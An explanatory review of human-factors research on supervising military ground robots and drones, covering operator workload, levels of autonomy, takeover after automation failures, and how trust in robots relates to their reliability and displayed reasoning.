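Research on drones suggests that operators become overloaded with only a few vehicles. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) reviewed earlier studies in which operators performed better with two vehicles but struggled to manage three or more. In another simulation, each operator had four vehicles that could navigate and communicate on their own. Workload exceeded the acceptable limit for most of the mission, even though the setting was benign, and performance suffered whenever the operator had to communicate.

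Rebensky and colleagues then designed an experiment around decisions made by several drones on a simulated surveillance mission. Each participant worked at four levels of autonomy: manual control, advice from the drones, management by consent, and a veto arrangement similar to management by exception. They expected workload to fall as the drones made more decisions, but were less sure that the mission would go better.

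The analysis included 41 of the 49 people who completed the study. It excluded two for limited English and six because their levels of trust or distrust were unusually far from the average. Removing outliers makes the results easier to analyse, but people who trust a machine far too much or too little are the most likely to cause an accident.

Studies disagree on the best level of autonomy for this kind of work. Rebensky and colleagues cite a 2002 aircraft simulation by Ruff and colleagues, in which management by consent gave the largest performance gains. In the Florida pedestrian simulation, management by consent produced the fewest correct responses. The tasks and scores were very different, so a level that suits aircraft looking for targets may be a bad choice for a ground robot among pedestrians.

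### A ground vehicle with a drone flying ahead

A drone can show the operator what lies further along the road, but it also adds another view to watch. Andersson and Othman (2026) tested such a setup in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The 33 participants watched videos of a simulated ground vehicle carrying supplies. A corner of the screen showed the view from a drone about 10 seconds ahead of the vehicle.

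In one mission, the vehicle made every decision and participants could not intervene. In the other, it stopped at possible obstacles, such as a parked truck or a stack of logs, and asked whether it should continue or let the participant take over. Participants answered by pressing a key and never had to drive.

The more autonomous version did not lighten participants' workload. Average mental demand was 6.46 on a 20-point scale when the vehicle made every decision and 6.27 when it prompted them for help, which is effectively no difference (*p* = 0.95). This fits with the RoboLeader experiment, in which the biggest relief came from removing constant work. Here the software only relieved participants of an occasional key press, and demand was already low.

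Participants felt more responsible for the outcome when they made the decisions, with an average rating of 3.85 out of 7, compared with 2.94 when they did not. This might make an operator watch more carefully, but Andersson and Othman did not test that.

The researchers also varied whether the drone's view agreed with the ground vehicle's. In half of the cases they analysed, the drone showed a blocked road while the ground vehicle showed a clear one. Participants chose to take over in 31.8 percent of these cases, compared with 7.6 percent when the two views agreed. The road was actually clear whenever the two views disagreed, so the drone's outdated view prompted many unnecessary takeovers.

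An unnecessary takeover could be dangerous even though the vehicle has already stopped. Once the operator starts driving, the vehicle may depend on that person to notice pedestrians, which manual operators did badly in the model city. The opposite error would be worse. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 14 metres in 10 seconds, so someone who was well clear of the road when the drone passed could be in front of the vehicle when it arrives. Andersson and Othman recommend showing the operator how old the drone's information is, which would help with both errors.

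Nearly all participants still wanted the drone's view, mostly because it helped them plan ahead. They rated their own awareness fairly highly: 5.39 out of 7 for perceiving relevant information, 4.97 for understanding how the situation was developing and 5.18 for reacting appropriately. They gave these ratings once, after both missions, so the scores cannot show whether autonomy affected awareness. Self-ratings can also be too high, because people usually do not know when they have missed something.

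### Who benefits most?

Average results can hide large differences between operators. Wright and colleagues gave participants a computer test of spatial orientation, the ability to imagine facing a different direction, and split them into two groups of 15.

The group with weaker orientation found more targets with each increase in assistance. The stronger group did best with partial assistance, and with fuller assistance it found only about as many targets as the weaker group. The groups differed even more in their awareness scores. With manual control, the stronger group answered 84 percent of the questions correctly and the weaker group 57 percent. Software assistance raised the weaker group's score nearly to the stronger group's but did not appear to help the stronger group.

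One possible explanation is that planning the route kept the stronger group engaged, and that they paid less attention once the software did it for them. But they still had higher awareness scores than the weaker group at every level, which suggests that they had not simply lost track of the convoy. The experiment cannot show whether this explanation is correct.

This evidence does not yet justify assigning operators different levels of autonomy. A second spatial test, in which participants compared pictures of rotated cubes, showed no such pattern. The researchers also looked for differences by gaming experience and by how well people thought they could control their attention. With this many comparisons and such small groups, some differences will appear by chance.

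The evidence on video game experience is more consistent. In the 2013 experiment, the 13 people who often played action games scored higher on awareness. Barnes and colleagues report that gamers also found more targets in earlier RoboLeader experiments, as did people with better spatial ability. In the Chalmers experiment, gamers rated their mental demand about 13.5 percentage points lower than non-gamers. Gaming may train useful skills, or people who already have those skills may enjoy games more.

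Habits from ordinary driving may also affect how quickly operators decide. In the Chalmers experiment, people who drove frequently took about two seconds longer to decide whether to take over. The vehicle had already stopped, so the delay did little harm and might even reflect greater care, but it would be dangerous if the vehicle were still moving.

An army could respond by selecting operators with strong spatial skills, as Lathan and Tracey suggested. In their 2002 experiment, cited by Wright and colleagues, such people steered a robot through a maze faster and with fewer errors. Armies that cannot be so selective could instead give operators modest assistance, which nearly closed the awareness gap in the RoboLeader results.

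### Better controls without more autonomy

Better controls can also lighten an operator's workload while leaving the operator to make all the same decisions. The Army's safe-operations programme tried several such controls, and Barnes and colleagues summarise the results.

At Fort Benning, Elizabeth Redden's group tested speech commands on small teleoperated robots. When soldiers had to steer the robot and move its arm at the same time, steering by hand and controlling the arm by voice saved time and effort. Speech was also faster for choosing items from a menu, such as enlarging a photograph of a suspected bomb. It worked badly for aiming and steering, because each spoken command produces a separate step, whereas a joystick allows a smooth movement that the operator can correct along the way. Soldiers therefore needed both kinds of control.

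This division also makes sense for safety. A soldier on foot who can give some orders by voice has more chance to look up from the controller and notice people nearby. But an operator who had to steer round a pedestrian by calling out small turns would probably be worse off than one using the controller.

Another group at Fort Benning worked with Dutch researchers on telepresence, the sense of being where the robot is. The operator saw in three dimensions and turned the camera by moving their head. In the first experiment, which used a fairly easy task, soldiers preferred telepresence to conventional controls but did not find significantly more targets, gain awareness or report a lower workload.

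The second experiment was harder and added three-dimensional sound, so that operators could hear which direction a target was in. They identified targets better, responded faster and had a lower workload than with a helmet display and joystick. The sound may explain much of this improvement, because each target in the experiment made a noise, whereas pedestrians are often hard to hear, particularly next to a diesel engine. The equipment was also too bulky for infantry, and a soldier who feels present at the robot's location may pay less attention to their own surroundings.

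In the bomb-disposal experiment at Fort Leonard Wood, nine participants drove a Talon robot and used it to search for and handle objects. They worked significantly faster with a three-dimensional view than with a flat one. They also tended to work faster with touch feedback from the robot's arm, but that difference was not significant. Both features significantly reduced workload.

With nine participants, the experiment could detect only fairly large effects, so touch feedback may still save time. Speed is also an incomplete measure of safety in bomb disposal. The robot already keeps the soldier away from the device, and finer control would improve safety by reducing accidental detonations or how often a soldier has to walk over and finish the job by hand.

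## What happens when the autonomy fails and a person must take over?

Autonomy reduces an operator's workload while it runs well, but it also lets their attention drift. They often have to take over when they know least about what is happening, and must work that out before they can steer safely. In one series of Army trials, operators rated their workload more than three times as high when they had to step in. Laboratory experiments suggest that failures are harder to handle when more of the task is automated, though researchers dispute whether this applies to trained professionals in complex jobs.

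### Why takeover is slow

Suppose a robot is driving down a street at 30 km/h and its software fails to detect a casualty lying in the road. The operator, who has been reading a message, must first notice that something is wrong. No alarm will sound, because the software hasn't detected anything.

The person taking over has to rebuild a picture of the scene, including where the vehicle is, which way the camera points and who else is nearby. They also have to work out what the machine is doing, since a vehicle about to swerve calls for a different response from one about to drive straight on. They can act only after doing this, and switching to manual control may take several steps.

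If these stages took 2, 2, 1 and 1 seconds, the vehicle would travel 50 metres before it began to respond. The times are invented, but they show why a person who has been steering all along has an advantage, because they already know most of what someone taking over has to find out. A stop button is valuable for the same reason, since an operator can stop a vehicle before working out what it was about to do, whereas steering it safely requires knowing what is around it.

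Researchers call an operator who has lost track in this way "out of the loop". Long experience with a good system may make the problem worse. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) describes a paradox in automated cars. The technology handles frequent, minor hazards, while the driver remains responsible for rare, severe ones. Drivers therefore get less practice at the skills they need in an emergency, and those skills may fade faster than engineers can automate the remaining hazards.

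### Taking over a real vehicle at Fort Bliss

In September 2008, Alban and colleagues tested takeovers at Fort Bliss, Texas. Thirteen soldiers, all trained as tank drivers, sat at a workstation in a moving armoured vehicle and controlled a smaller unmanned one. The course covered 3.3 km of desert road, at no more than 16 km/h. Each soldier drove it six times, twice in each of three modes:

- **Teleoperation:** the soldier drove throughout, with a joystick, accelerator and brake.
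- **Autonomy with teleoperated takeover:** the vehicle drove itself until the soldier stopped it, switched to manual control and drove past the obstacle.
- **Autonomy with a steerable waypoint:** the soldier moved a target point 20 to 60 metres ahead of the vehicle, and the software chose the path towards it. The vehicle did not have to stop for the soldier to intervene.

The experimenters placed barrels and traffic cones along the route. The vehicle's laser sensor could detect the barrels, but the cones were too low, and a person lying in the road could be just as low. The planned route led straight into some of the cones, so soldiers had to spot them and intervene.

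| | Teleoperation | Autonomy with teleoperated takeover | Autonomy with steerable waypoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission time (seconds) | 1,004 | 1,426 | 1,471 |
| Time to pass an obstacle (seconds) | 19.6 | 26.4 | 30.8 |
| Time stationary at an obstacle (seconds) | 0.02 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Average distance from the ideal route at obstacles (metres) | 1.21 | 1.21 | 2.25 |
| Accuracy in predicting what would happen next (score) | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
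| Time to answer prediction questions (seconds) | 11.3 | 8.8 | 12.8 |

Missions took 42 percent longer with teleoperated takeover than with teleoperation alone, and 47 percent longer with the steerable waypoint. The course was unusually difficult for the software because the experimenters had filled it with obstacles the software's sensor could not detect. Even in the autonomous modes, soldiers controlled the vehicle more than half the time. On a long, empty road they would have intervened less, and autonomy would probably have added less time.

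Some of the delay came from having to stop the vehicle to change modes. The soldiers wanted to switch modes without stopping, which would help a vehicle under fire. Near pedestrians, though, the stop gives the operator a few seconds to look around before driving, so removing it could make takeovers more dangerous.

About once a minute, the soldiers heard a question over their headphones. Some questions were about the present, such as the vehicle's current heading, and the mode made no significant difference to the answers. Others required a prediction, such as how long the vehicle would take to reach the next area to scout. Soldiers answered the prediction questions significantly more slowly with the steerable waypoint than in either other mode. They also answered them less accurately in both autonomous modes, though not significantly (*p* = 0.09).

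Alban and colleagues suggest that a person driving the vehicle already has its state in mind, whereas a person supervising it has to search the display. That fits the theory of takeover, but the questions were mostly about the vehicle, not the people near it.

The soldiers disliked the steerable waypoint. They described "fighting the bot" and said it "doesn't do what you want". They gave it 4 out of 10, compared with 9 for teleoperation and 7 for the autonomous driving system as a whole. Four of the 13 said they would use it on a mission, but only with improvements. The soldier chose where the vehicle should go but the software chose the route, so the vehicle could take a path the soldier did not expect. The vehicle also seemed to stop more often while the software computed its next move.

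Alban and colleagues partly blame the training, which lasted half a day instead of the several weeks a soldier normally spends on a new system. They also point out that tank drivers learn to keep direct control of their vehicle at all times. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. More training might make the waypoint less frustrating, but a control that needs weeks of practice is a poor choice for emergencies.

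All 13 soldiers said they would use the autonomous driving system in the field because it would free them for other tasks, such as searching for roadside bombs. But they worried about unexpected behaviour, about driving in towns, and about water, which the system did not treat as an obstacle.

The experiment provides limited evidence about safety for two reasons. The published results include no count of cones hit, which would have been the closest measure to a collision rate. The soldiers also knew they would have to deal with obstacles and had practised this in a simulator. An operator who has to take over after an hour of uneventful driving would probably do worse.

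### A vehicle that needs help every other run

The Army Research Laboratory measured how much effort it took operators to step in during three earlier field trials of the same type of vehicle, the Experimental Unmanned Vehicle. Schipani's *An Evaluation of Operator Workload, During Partially-Autonomous Vehicle Operations* reports on 646 runs through desert in Utah and through woods and a mock urban area in Pennsylvania. The 3,500-pound (1.6-tonne) vehicle drove itself until it got stuck or the operator saw one of about 15 conditions that allowed them to intervene. For example, it signalled for help after backing up three times without finding a way past an obstacle.

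| | Desert | Woods | Urban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 177 | 181 | 288 |
| Autonomy rate | 98.3% | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| Interventions | 48 | 177 | 106 |
| Workload without intervention (out of 10) | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Workload during intervention (out of 10) | 5.8 | 7.75 | 6.1 |

On average, the vehicle covered terrain unaided 94.5 percent of the time, but operators still intervened 331 times, or about once every two runs. In the woods, they intervened almost once per run. An army that planned to give each operator several vehicles would therefore need to know how often each vehicle needs help and how likely two are to need it at once.

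Across all three sites, workload averaged 1.97 when operators did not intervene and 6.55 when they did. Time pressure was the largest source of workload, followed by mental demand. The operators had no other duties, whereas soldiers usually would.

The exact size of the jump is less certain. Almost all of the main data came from two civilian technicians, so the 646 runs provide a lot of information about the terrain but little about how other people would cope. When an operator was too busy during teleoperation to give a requested rating, the experimenter recorded the maximum, which is a reasonable guess but raises the average for interventions. Schipani also compared driving with watching, and driving would be harder even without the surprise of a takeover. Separating the effect of driving from the effect of that surprise would have required runs in which the operator drove all the way.

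Planners also struggled to predict where the vehicle would need help. In the woods, rain and snow made the supposedly easier course slippery, and operators intervened there 110 times, compared with 67 times on the harder one. A rule telling operators to pay attention only on stretches expected to be difficult would have made them less attentive where the vehicle needed more help that week.

The harder urban course included human-shaped mannequins among the wrecked cars and rubble. Schipani's analysis covers the operators' workload but not how the vehicle behaved around the mannequins, so it cannot show how often an intervention would have prevented harm to a pedestrian.

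### Does more automation make failure worse?

Fort Bliss and the three earlier trials compared driving with supervising, but they could not show whether each extra step of automation makes failures harder to handle. A 2014 meta-analysis led by Linda Onnasch addressed that question by pooling 18 experiments from fields such as aviation and process control. Its result is known as the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain the prediction that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but does more damage when it fails.

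The 18 experiments used very different tasks and scores, so the researchers compared them using ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated. A condition counted as more automated if the software had more authority or handled a later stage of the job, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information. They then ranked the same conditions by result, treating two conditions as tied unless their results differed significantly.

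To compare the two rankings, they calculated Kendall's tau. Without ties, it is

*τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.*

Three levels of automation give three pairs to compare. If performance improves at each step, all three pairs agree and τ is 1. If the middle level does best and the highest comes second, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. A τ of −1 means the result fell at every step. The researchers averaged these values across experiments.

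| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ with more automation | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Operator's rating of workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The clearest result is that automation helps during routine work. The harm after a failure is smaller and was measured in fewer experiments, and the loss of awareness is only just statistically significant. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. This variation may explain why awareness did not fall in the RoboLeader convoy experiment, where the software worked throughout.

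The drawback seemed greatest when software went from analysing information to choosing the action. Six experiments included this change, but only two of them measured performance after a failure, so the average of −0.90 for that outcome is much weaker evidence than it looks. The proposed reason for the drawback is that people lose familiarity with the situation when they only watch instead of choosing actions themselves.

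This finding is compatible with the Florida experiments, in which shared control worked best when software chose the response. In a military robot, software that applies the rules well improves results while it works, but an operator who never makes those choices may be less prepared when it breaks down.

### Does the pattern hold for professionals?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that much about complex work can be learned from the meta-analysis. In their 2018 commentary, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students. Two of the four recruited air traffic controllers or airline pilots, and the other two used military personnel whose expertise did not fully match the task. These four showed no consistent benefit from automation in routine work, and the three that measured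 situation awareness found no significant effect on it.

Four experiments are too few to show that the effect is absent. But the objection matters for armies, because a student who learned a task that morning may lose track of it more easily than a soldier who has done it for years. The soldier may also have learned when the machine tends to fail.

Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether levels are a useful way to think about automation. They cite a report for the US aviation regulator that found several airlines had adopted rigid levels for cockpit automation and later abandoned them. Pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features separately, so the combinations do not follow a single order from less to more automation.

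Jamieson and Skraaning were responding to an article by Kaber, who had helped to develop one of the ten-level scales. Kaber accepted that individual experiments gave inconsistent results, but argued that levels were useful to designers and that researchers should not discard them without a replacement. Kaber proposed describing in more detail what people do at each level. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that adding detail to a faulty concept would not make it predict better. Thomas Sheridan, who co-wrote the original scale, was also sceptical, suggesting in a comment quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* that a science of dividing work between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective".

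By 2019, after the debate, Kaber recommended keeping levels as one tool among several. Designers would use them early in a project to set out who could do what, then use other methods to study how people and software depend on each other in a prototype. This is a sensible way to design a robot, and it no longer relies on the levels to predict everything. But Kaber was defending the levels as useful to designers, and offered no new evidence that the pattern in the meta-analysis holds outside the laboratory.

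Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then looked for such evidence themselves. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they had licensed operating crews carry out realistic procedures in a full nuclear power plant simulator. The crews' awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Their workload and handling of failures did not follow the predicted pattern either.

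Wickens and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the meta-analysis, replied directly. They argue that the study tested the wrong kind of failure. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, such as a robot's steering software stopping. In the simulator, a valve in the plant stuck while the software that guided the crew kept working, which for a robot would be like a burst tyre. They also object that the awareness test measured whether crews knew which readings were important, not what the readings were. The study had only eight crews and no measure of routine performance, and the crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased.

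The point about the valve is the strongest here, because we can learn little about how people cope without software from how much it helps them when it works. But Wickens and colleagues concede that the meta-analysis lacked professionals in realistic settings, and they call its application to complex work an open question. They also note that aviation accident reports often identify the same kinds of problem, and the Patriot missile shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 suggest that military crews face them too. An army can't safely assume that training alone solves the takeover problem, but it also can't use the meta-analysis to predict how much worse a given level of autonomy will make takeovers.

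### Changing the level during the task

If a fixed level of autonomy leaves the operator overloaded at some times and inattentive at others, the level could change during the task. This is called adaptive automation when the system makes the change and adaptable automation when the operator does. Chiou and colleagues tested adaptable robots, whose operators switched modes themselves. After experimenters at Fort Bliss had to prompt the soldiers about which mode to use, Alban and colleagues suggested that the vehicle could offer several modes and recommend one for the terrain.

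An adaptive system needs a trigger. This can be the operator's state, such as signs of high workload that prompt the system to take over a task. *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) includes methods for classifying that state in its history of the field. Other triggers are events, such as a fault or a sudden rise in traffic, and the operator's performance, such as a run of missed targets. A hybrid system might act only when performance drops and workload is high.

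*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled 35 experiments to compare adaptive or adaptable automation with fixed automation or manual control. The experiments came from a search covering 2000 to August 2025 and included simulated process control and the supervision of several drones. Johnson measured the differences using Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

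| Outcome | Average improvement (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Wider than the others |

If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.30 means the average person with adaptive automation would do better than about 62 percent of people without it, which is a useful but not dramatic gain. Johnson gives the figures as approximate, so they indicate the direction of the effect more reliably than its exact size. Some of the benefit may come from having any automation at all, because the comparison groups included people with none.

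Few laboratory studies could measure accidents, so "safety" here mostly means awareness scores and responses to failures. These measures do not show whether adaptive robots hit fewer people.

The choice of trigger made a large difference. Systems that responded to the operator's state produced the largest gains, followed by those that responded to events. Systems that responded to the operator's performance produced the smallest and least consistent gains. In experiments by Sauer and colleagues, these systems sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety compared with the alternatives. An operator who makes a small mistake and expects to correct it may resent software that immediately takes over the task.

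The best trigger, physical signs of the operator's workload, may be the hardest to use in a military vehicle. In Schipani's trials, field conditions ruled out the equipment needed to record those signs. An event trigger is simpler because it doesn't require measuring anything about the operator. For example, a robot could slow down and alert its operator whenever it entered a crowded street.

Adaptive automation can also create the problem it is meant to solve, because the operator has to take over every time the system hands a task back. An operator who does not notice the change may keep waiting for software that is no longer in control. Johnson found that systems worked better when they showed who was in control and why, and let the operator quickly override a change. For a robot near people, it would also be safer to hand over early or while stationary than in the middle of an encounter.

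Some adaptive systems hand work back to keep the operator alert. Experiments have found that people then notice critical changes more reliably than under constant high automation. Whether this also preserves their driving skills is much less clear. Only two of Johnson's 35 studies tested manual performance afterwards. One found no difference from fixed automation, and the other a slight decline.

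## Does trust in a robot match how safe it is?

Operators decide when to step in partly based on how much they trust the robot, and their trust can be a poor guide. In the Florida pedestrian simulation, they trusted management by consent more than full autonomy but made fewer correct responses under management by consent. Displays that show a robot's reasoning can help people judge when to rely on it, but better decisions do not always come with higher trust ratings. Researchers have also measured trust during military exercises and flight tests, but did not compare it with how often the machine endangered someone.

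### Too much trust and too little

Ososky, Schuster and colleagues (2013) argue in *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams* that designers should aim for trust that fits what a robot can do, rather than as much trust as possible. An operator who trusts a robot too much stops checking it, so nobody intervenes when the software mistakes a person for a pile of rubbish. One who trusts it too little may cancel a correct stop, or switch off the automatic brake after a few needless stops, which also leaves pedestrians less protected. Persuading operators to trust the robot more would reduce needless interventions, but they would also catch fewer errors.

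An imperfect robot can still be useful if people can predict how it will fail. Ososky and colleagues cite a 2005 review in which ground robots ran for only 6 to 20 hours between failures. A soldier who knows that a vehicle's laser sensor misses low objects can watch for people lying in the road and leave the rest to the software.

Trust also has to vary from case to case. Suppose software makes the right choice 90 times in 100, and an operator accepts 90 of its 100 suggestions, so the operator's reliance matches the software's reliability. If the operator chooses the ten rejections at random, about nine of them will be correct suggestions. If rejecting a correct suggestion always leads to a wrong decision, and rejecting a wrong one always leads to a right decision, about 82 of the 100 final decisions will be correct, compared with 90 if the operator had accepted everything. The operator needs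 to be more suspicious when the software is more likely to be wrong, such as when smoke covers the street.

How often people use a robot is a poor measure of their trust in it. A soldier may always send even an unreliable robot to deal with a bomb, because the alternative is to go in person. People can also grow attached to a machine without thinking it especially capable. Ososky and colleagues mention a soldier in Iraq who ran across a battlefield under machine-gun fire to "rescue" a robot.

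### What did the pedestrian study's trust ratings measure?

In their 2013 review, Barnes and colleagues call trust "a poor predictor of performance" in the Florida simulation and conclude that operators' trust in management by consent was misplaced. Whether that trust was misplaced depends on what operators meant by their ratings. The review does not list the questions, which came from the Florida group's own scale. Operators who gave high ratings could have believed the software was reliable, felt in control, or simply felt comfortable.

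Belief in the software's reliability is the least convincing explanation, because operators working by consent often changed correct suggestions. They would be unlikely to do that if they thought the software chose well.

The operators' high ratings fit a feeling of control better than trust in the software. The robot always waited for approval, so it could not carry out a choice that the operator had not seen. Researchers often define trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Asking for consent makes the operator less vulnerable to the software's mistakes, so operators may have rated the arrangement highly because it required less trust. The pause may also have made the task more comfortable by giving them time to think.

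Operators' trust was reasonable if they meant that the robot would not run anyone over before the operator had looked, but they were wrong if they meant that the arrangement would produce the most correct responses. The score also penalised needless waiting, so a mismatch between trust and score does not prove that trust was out of line with pedestrian safety.

Ososky and colleagues separate trust in a machine's competence from trust in its intentions, the belief that it will act for the good of the team. If a questionnaire combines these with comfort and control, researchers cannot tell which of them changed. Researchers could instead ask operators how often they think the software chooses correctly, then compare the answer with the true figure of 60 or 90 percent. They could also ask how likely operators think the robot is to injure someone. Comparing both answers with the operators' overrides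 would show whether operators acted on their beliefs.

### False alarms and misses

Two equally reliable robots can affect trust differently if they make different kinds of mistakes. Chen and Barnes review the earlier research on this in *Autonomous Systems* (2013), a collection of papers from the Army Research Laboratory. Frequent false alarms reduce compliance, people's willingness to respond to an alert. Frequent misses reduce reliance, their willingness to assume that all is well when there is no alert.

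Several experiments had suggested that false alarms were worse overall than misses. Operators began to ignore the alerts, and their performance on other tasks fell at least as much as it did with a system that missed things. In a 2007 pooled analysis, Wickens and Dixon found that automation with a reliability below about 70 percent was worse than none.

Chen, Barnes and Kenny (2011), in *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control*, tested this with RoboLeader. Each operator managed four robots while searching their video for targets. The researchers made RoboLeader's recommendations prone to either false alarms or misses, and set its reliability at 60 or 90 percent.

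This time operators scanned the scene better overall with the agent prone to false alarms than with the one prone to misses. Barnes and colleagues attribute this to a map on the operator's screen that showed where the robots were. After an alert, the operator could glance at the map, see whether there was a problem and return to the video. With an agent that missed problems, the operator had to keep checking the map in case something had gone wrong without an alert.

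In a hypothetical half-hour mission where each map check takes 2 seconds, an operator would spend 12 seconds checking six false alarms. An operator who expects misses and checks every 20 seconds would make 90 checks, which would take 3 minutes.

The awareness scores support this explanation. Operators with the miss-prone agent did better on questions about the map, which suggests they spent more time looking at it and less looking for targets. Operators who were confident in their ability to control their attention coped better with misses.

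Barnes and colleagues recommend favouring false alarms only if operators can check them easily and there are not too many. The alerts in this experiment concerned the robots' routes, but an alert about a pedestrian would be just as easy to check if the screen marked the spot on clear video. If the video were dark or the alert gave no location, each check would take longer and operators might start ignoring the alerts.

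### Showing the robot's reasoning

Army researchers call a display transparent if it shows what a robot is doing and why, and they define three levels of transparency. The first level shows the robot's current status and plan, the second adds the reasoning behind the plan, and the third adds the predicted outcome and its uncertainty. These levels correspond to Endsley's three layers of situation awareness.

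The 2017 review by Barnes and colleagues reports that in the base-defence experiment by Mercado and colleagues, trust ratings rose along with performance when participants saw all three levels. In the follow-up by Stowers and colleagues, information about uncertainty improved decisions without significantly raising trust, so the trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed the benefit.

Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, tested transparency for a small ground robot that accompanies infantry. Forty-five students watched an icon of the robot move across a map in six scenarios. The researchers divided them into three groups of 15:

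- **Status:** coloured icons showed the condition of the robot's battery, mechanical parts, sensors and communications.
- **Status and reasoning:** the map also marked areas that could help or hinder the robot, such as smooth ground or places at risk of shelling.
- **Status, reasoning and prediction:** the display also showed the robot's expected condition at the end of the route and which areas were uncertain.

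| | Status | Status and reasoning | Status, reasoning and prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust before and after, first questionnaire (11 to 77) | 54.6 → 52.7 | 57.2 → 60.7 | 61.5 → 60.1 |
| Trust before and after, second questionnaire (0 to 100) | 65.6 → 65.3 | 75.3 → 79.0 | 73.8 → 73.0 |
| Correct answers to four awareness questions | 78% | 78% | 76% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, out of 100) | 38 | 37 | 41 |

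On the first questionnaire, trust rose only in the group that saw status and reasoning. The change in trust differed between groups overall (*p* = 0.045), but no two groups differed significantly from each other. On the second questionnaire, the change in trust did not differ significantly between groups (*p* = 0.68), although the same people were rating the same robot. Workload did not differ significantly either.

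Adding information to the display did not always make it more useful. When the researchers asked which parts had helped, 11 of the 15 people who saw status and reasoning named the marked areas. Among those who also saw predictions, 12 named the basic status icons and nobody named the icons for the robot's predicted condition. People may rely on the simplest part of a crowded display, and a soldier under fire would have even less time to study the rest.

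Boyce and colleagues say that the groups were too small and that the experiment should be treated as a pilot study. The experiment also could not test calibration, because the students never had to accept or reject a decision and the researchers did not vary the robot's reliability. They had predicted that transparency would raise trust, but more trust is an improvement only if people trusted the robot too little before.

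Another experiment in the 2017 review came closer to testing calibration, because it included robots of differing ability. A simulated robot explained its decisions in text. Preliminary results suggested that people who understood why the robot made a decision were less likely to follow bad advice and more likely to accept good advice, even from a low-ability robot.

### Trust after a mistake

Explaining a robot's actions does not make up for its visible mistakes. The Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) describes an experiment in which participants watched simulated soldiers and a small robot move along a training course. The soldiers always responded correctly to events, but the robot sometimes misunderstood what was happening. The robot always gave some explanation for its actions, and in some trials also displayed its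 underlying logic.

Participants who saw a mistake trusted the robot less and rated it as less reliable, no matter how much of its reasoning they had seen. Their ratings recovered slowly if it made no more mistakes. They also remained less confident in their judgement of its reliability than people who had never seen an error. Showing more of the reasoning raised trust only for tasks in which the robot collected or filtered information.

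Participants also rated the unreliable robot as less safe. This is one of the few results in this research that directly concern safety, though it measures opinions of a simulated robot rather than near misses.

Lower trust after a mistake is often correct. Consider an observer who starts with no idea how reliable a robot is, treating every reliability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. If the robot's reliability stays constant, the observer's best estimate of the chance that its next decision will be correct is

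*(correct decisions seen + 1) / (all decisions seen + 2).*

After nine correct decisions, the estimated chance that the robot's next decision will be correct is 10/11, or 91 percent. If the tenth is wrong, the estimate drops to 10/12, or 83 percent. After 20 more correct decisions, it rises to 30/32, or 94 percent. With 30 correct decisions and no mistakes, it would be 31/32, or 97 percent. A rational person who saw the mistake would therefore still trust the robot slightly less than one who saw none, so a lasting gap in trust does not prove that people overreacted.

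Other research suggests that people do sometimes overreact when a system becomes less reliable. Ososky and colleagues cite an experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues on software that helped people diagnose faults. When its reliability fell from 100 to 80 percent, people rated it lower than others rated software that had been 80 percent reliable all along. They did not know why it had changed, so they may have suspected that it was still getting worse.

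Warning people in advance may prevent some of this. Lee and colleagues found in 2010 that a service robot's mistakes lowered people's ratings of it less if those people had been told about its limitations beforehand. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment* (2022) describes an online experiment in which participants guided a robot across a grid and could switch between driving it themselves and letting it drive. Some first received a report with the robot's prediction of its own performance. The report brought their trust closer to the robot's true ability and improved performance.

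The researchers measured trust partly by how participants divided control between themselves and the robot. Self-reported trust rose only slightly, so a questionnaire alone would have missed most of the change. A military robot could give a similar warning before it entered a crowded market at dusk. The warning would be useful only if the robot could assess itself accurately, and software that often fails to detect people may also underestimate how often it fails.

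### Crews at Fort Carson

In the 2020 exercises at Fort Carson, crews' trust in their armed robotic vehicles did not match their gunnery scores. Three of the four crews scored between 600 and 685 out of 700 points in live fire, and the fourth, which had the least experience, scored 299. Brewer and colleagues report that soldiers gave the vehicles low ratings despite the three high scores.

| Rating of the robotic vehicle (1 to 7, with 4 as neutral) | Operators | Gunners |
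|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 2.14 | 3.50 |
| Safe | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| Trustworthy | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| Autonomous capability | 1.43 | 2.00 |

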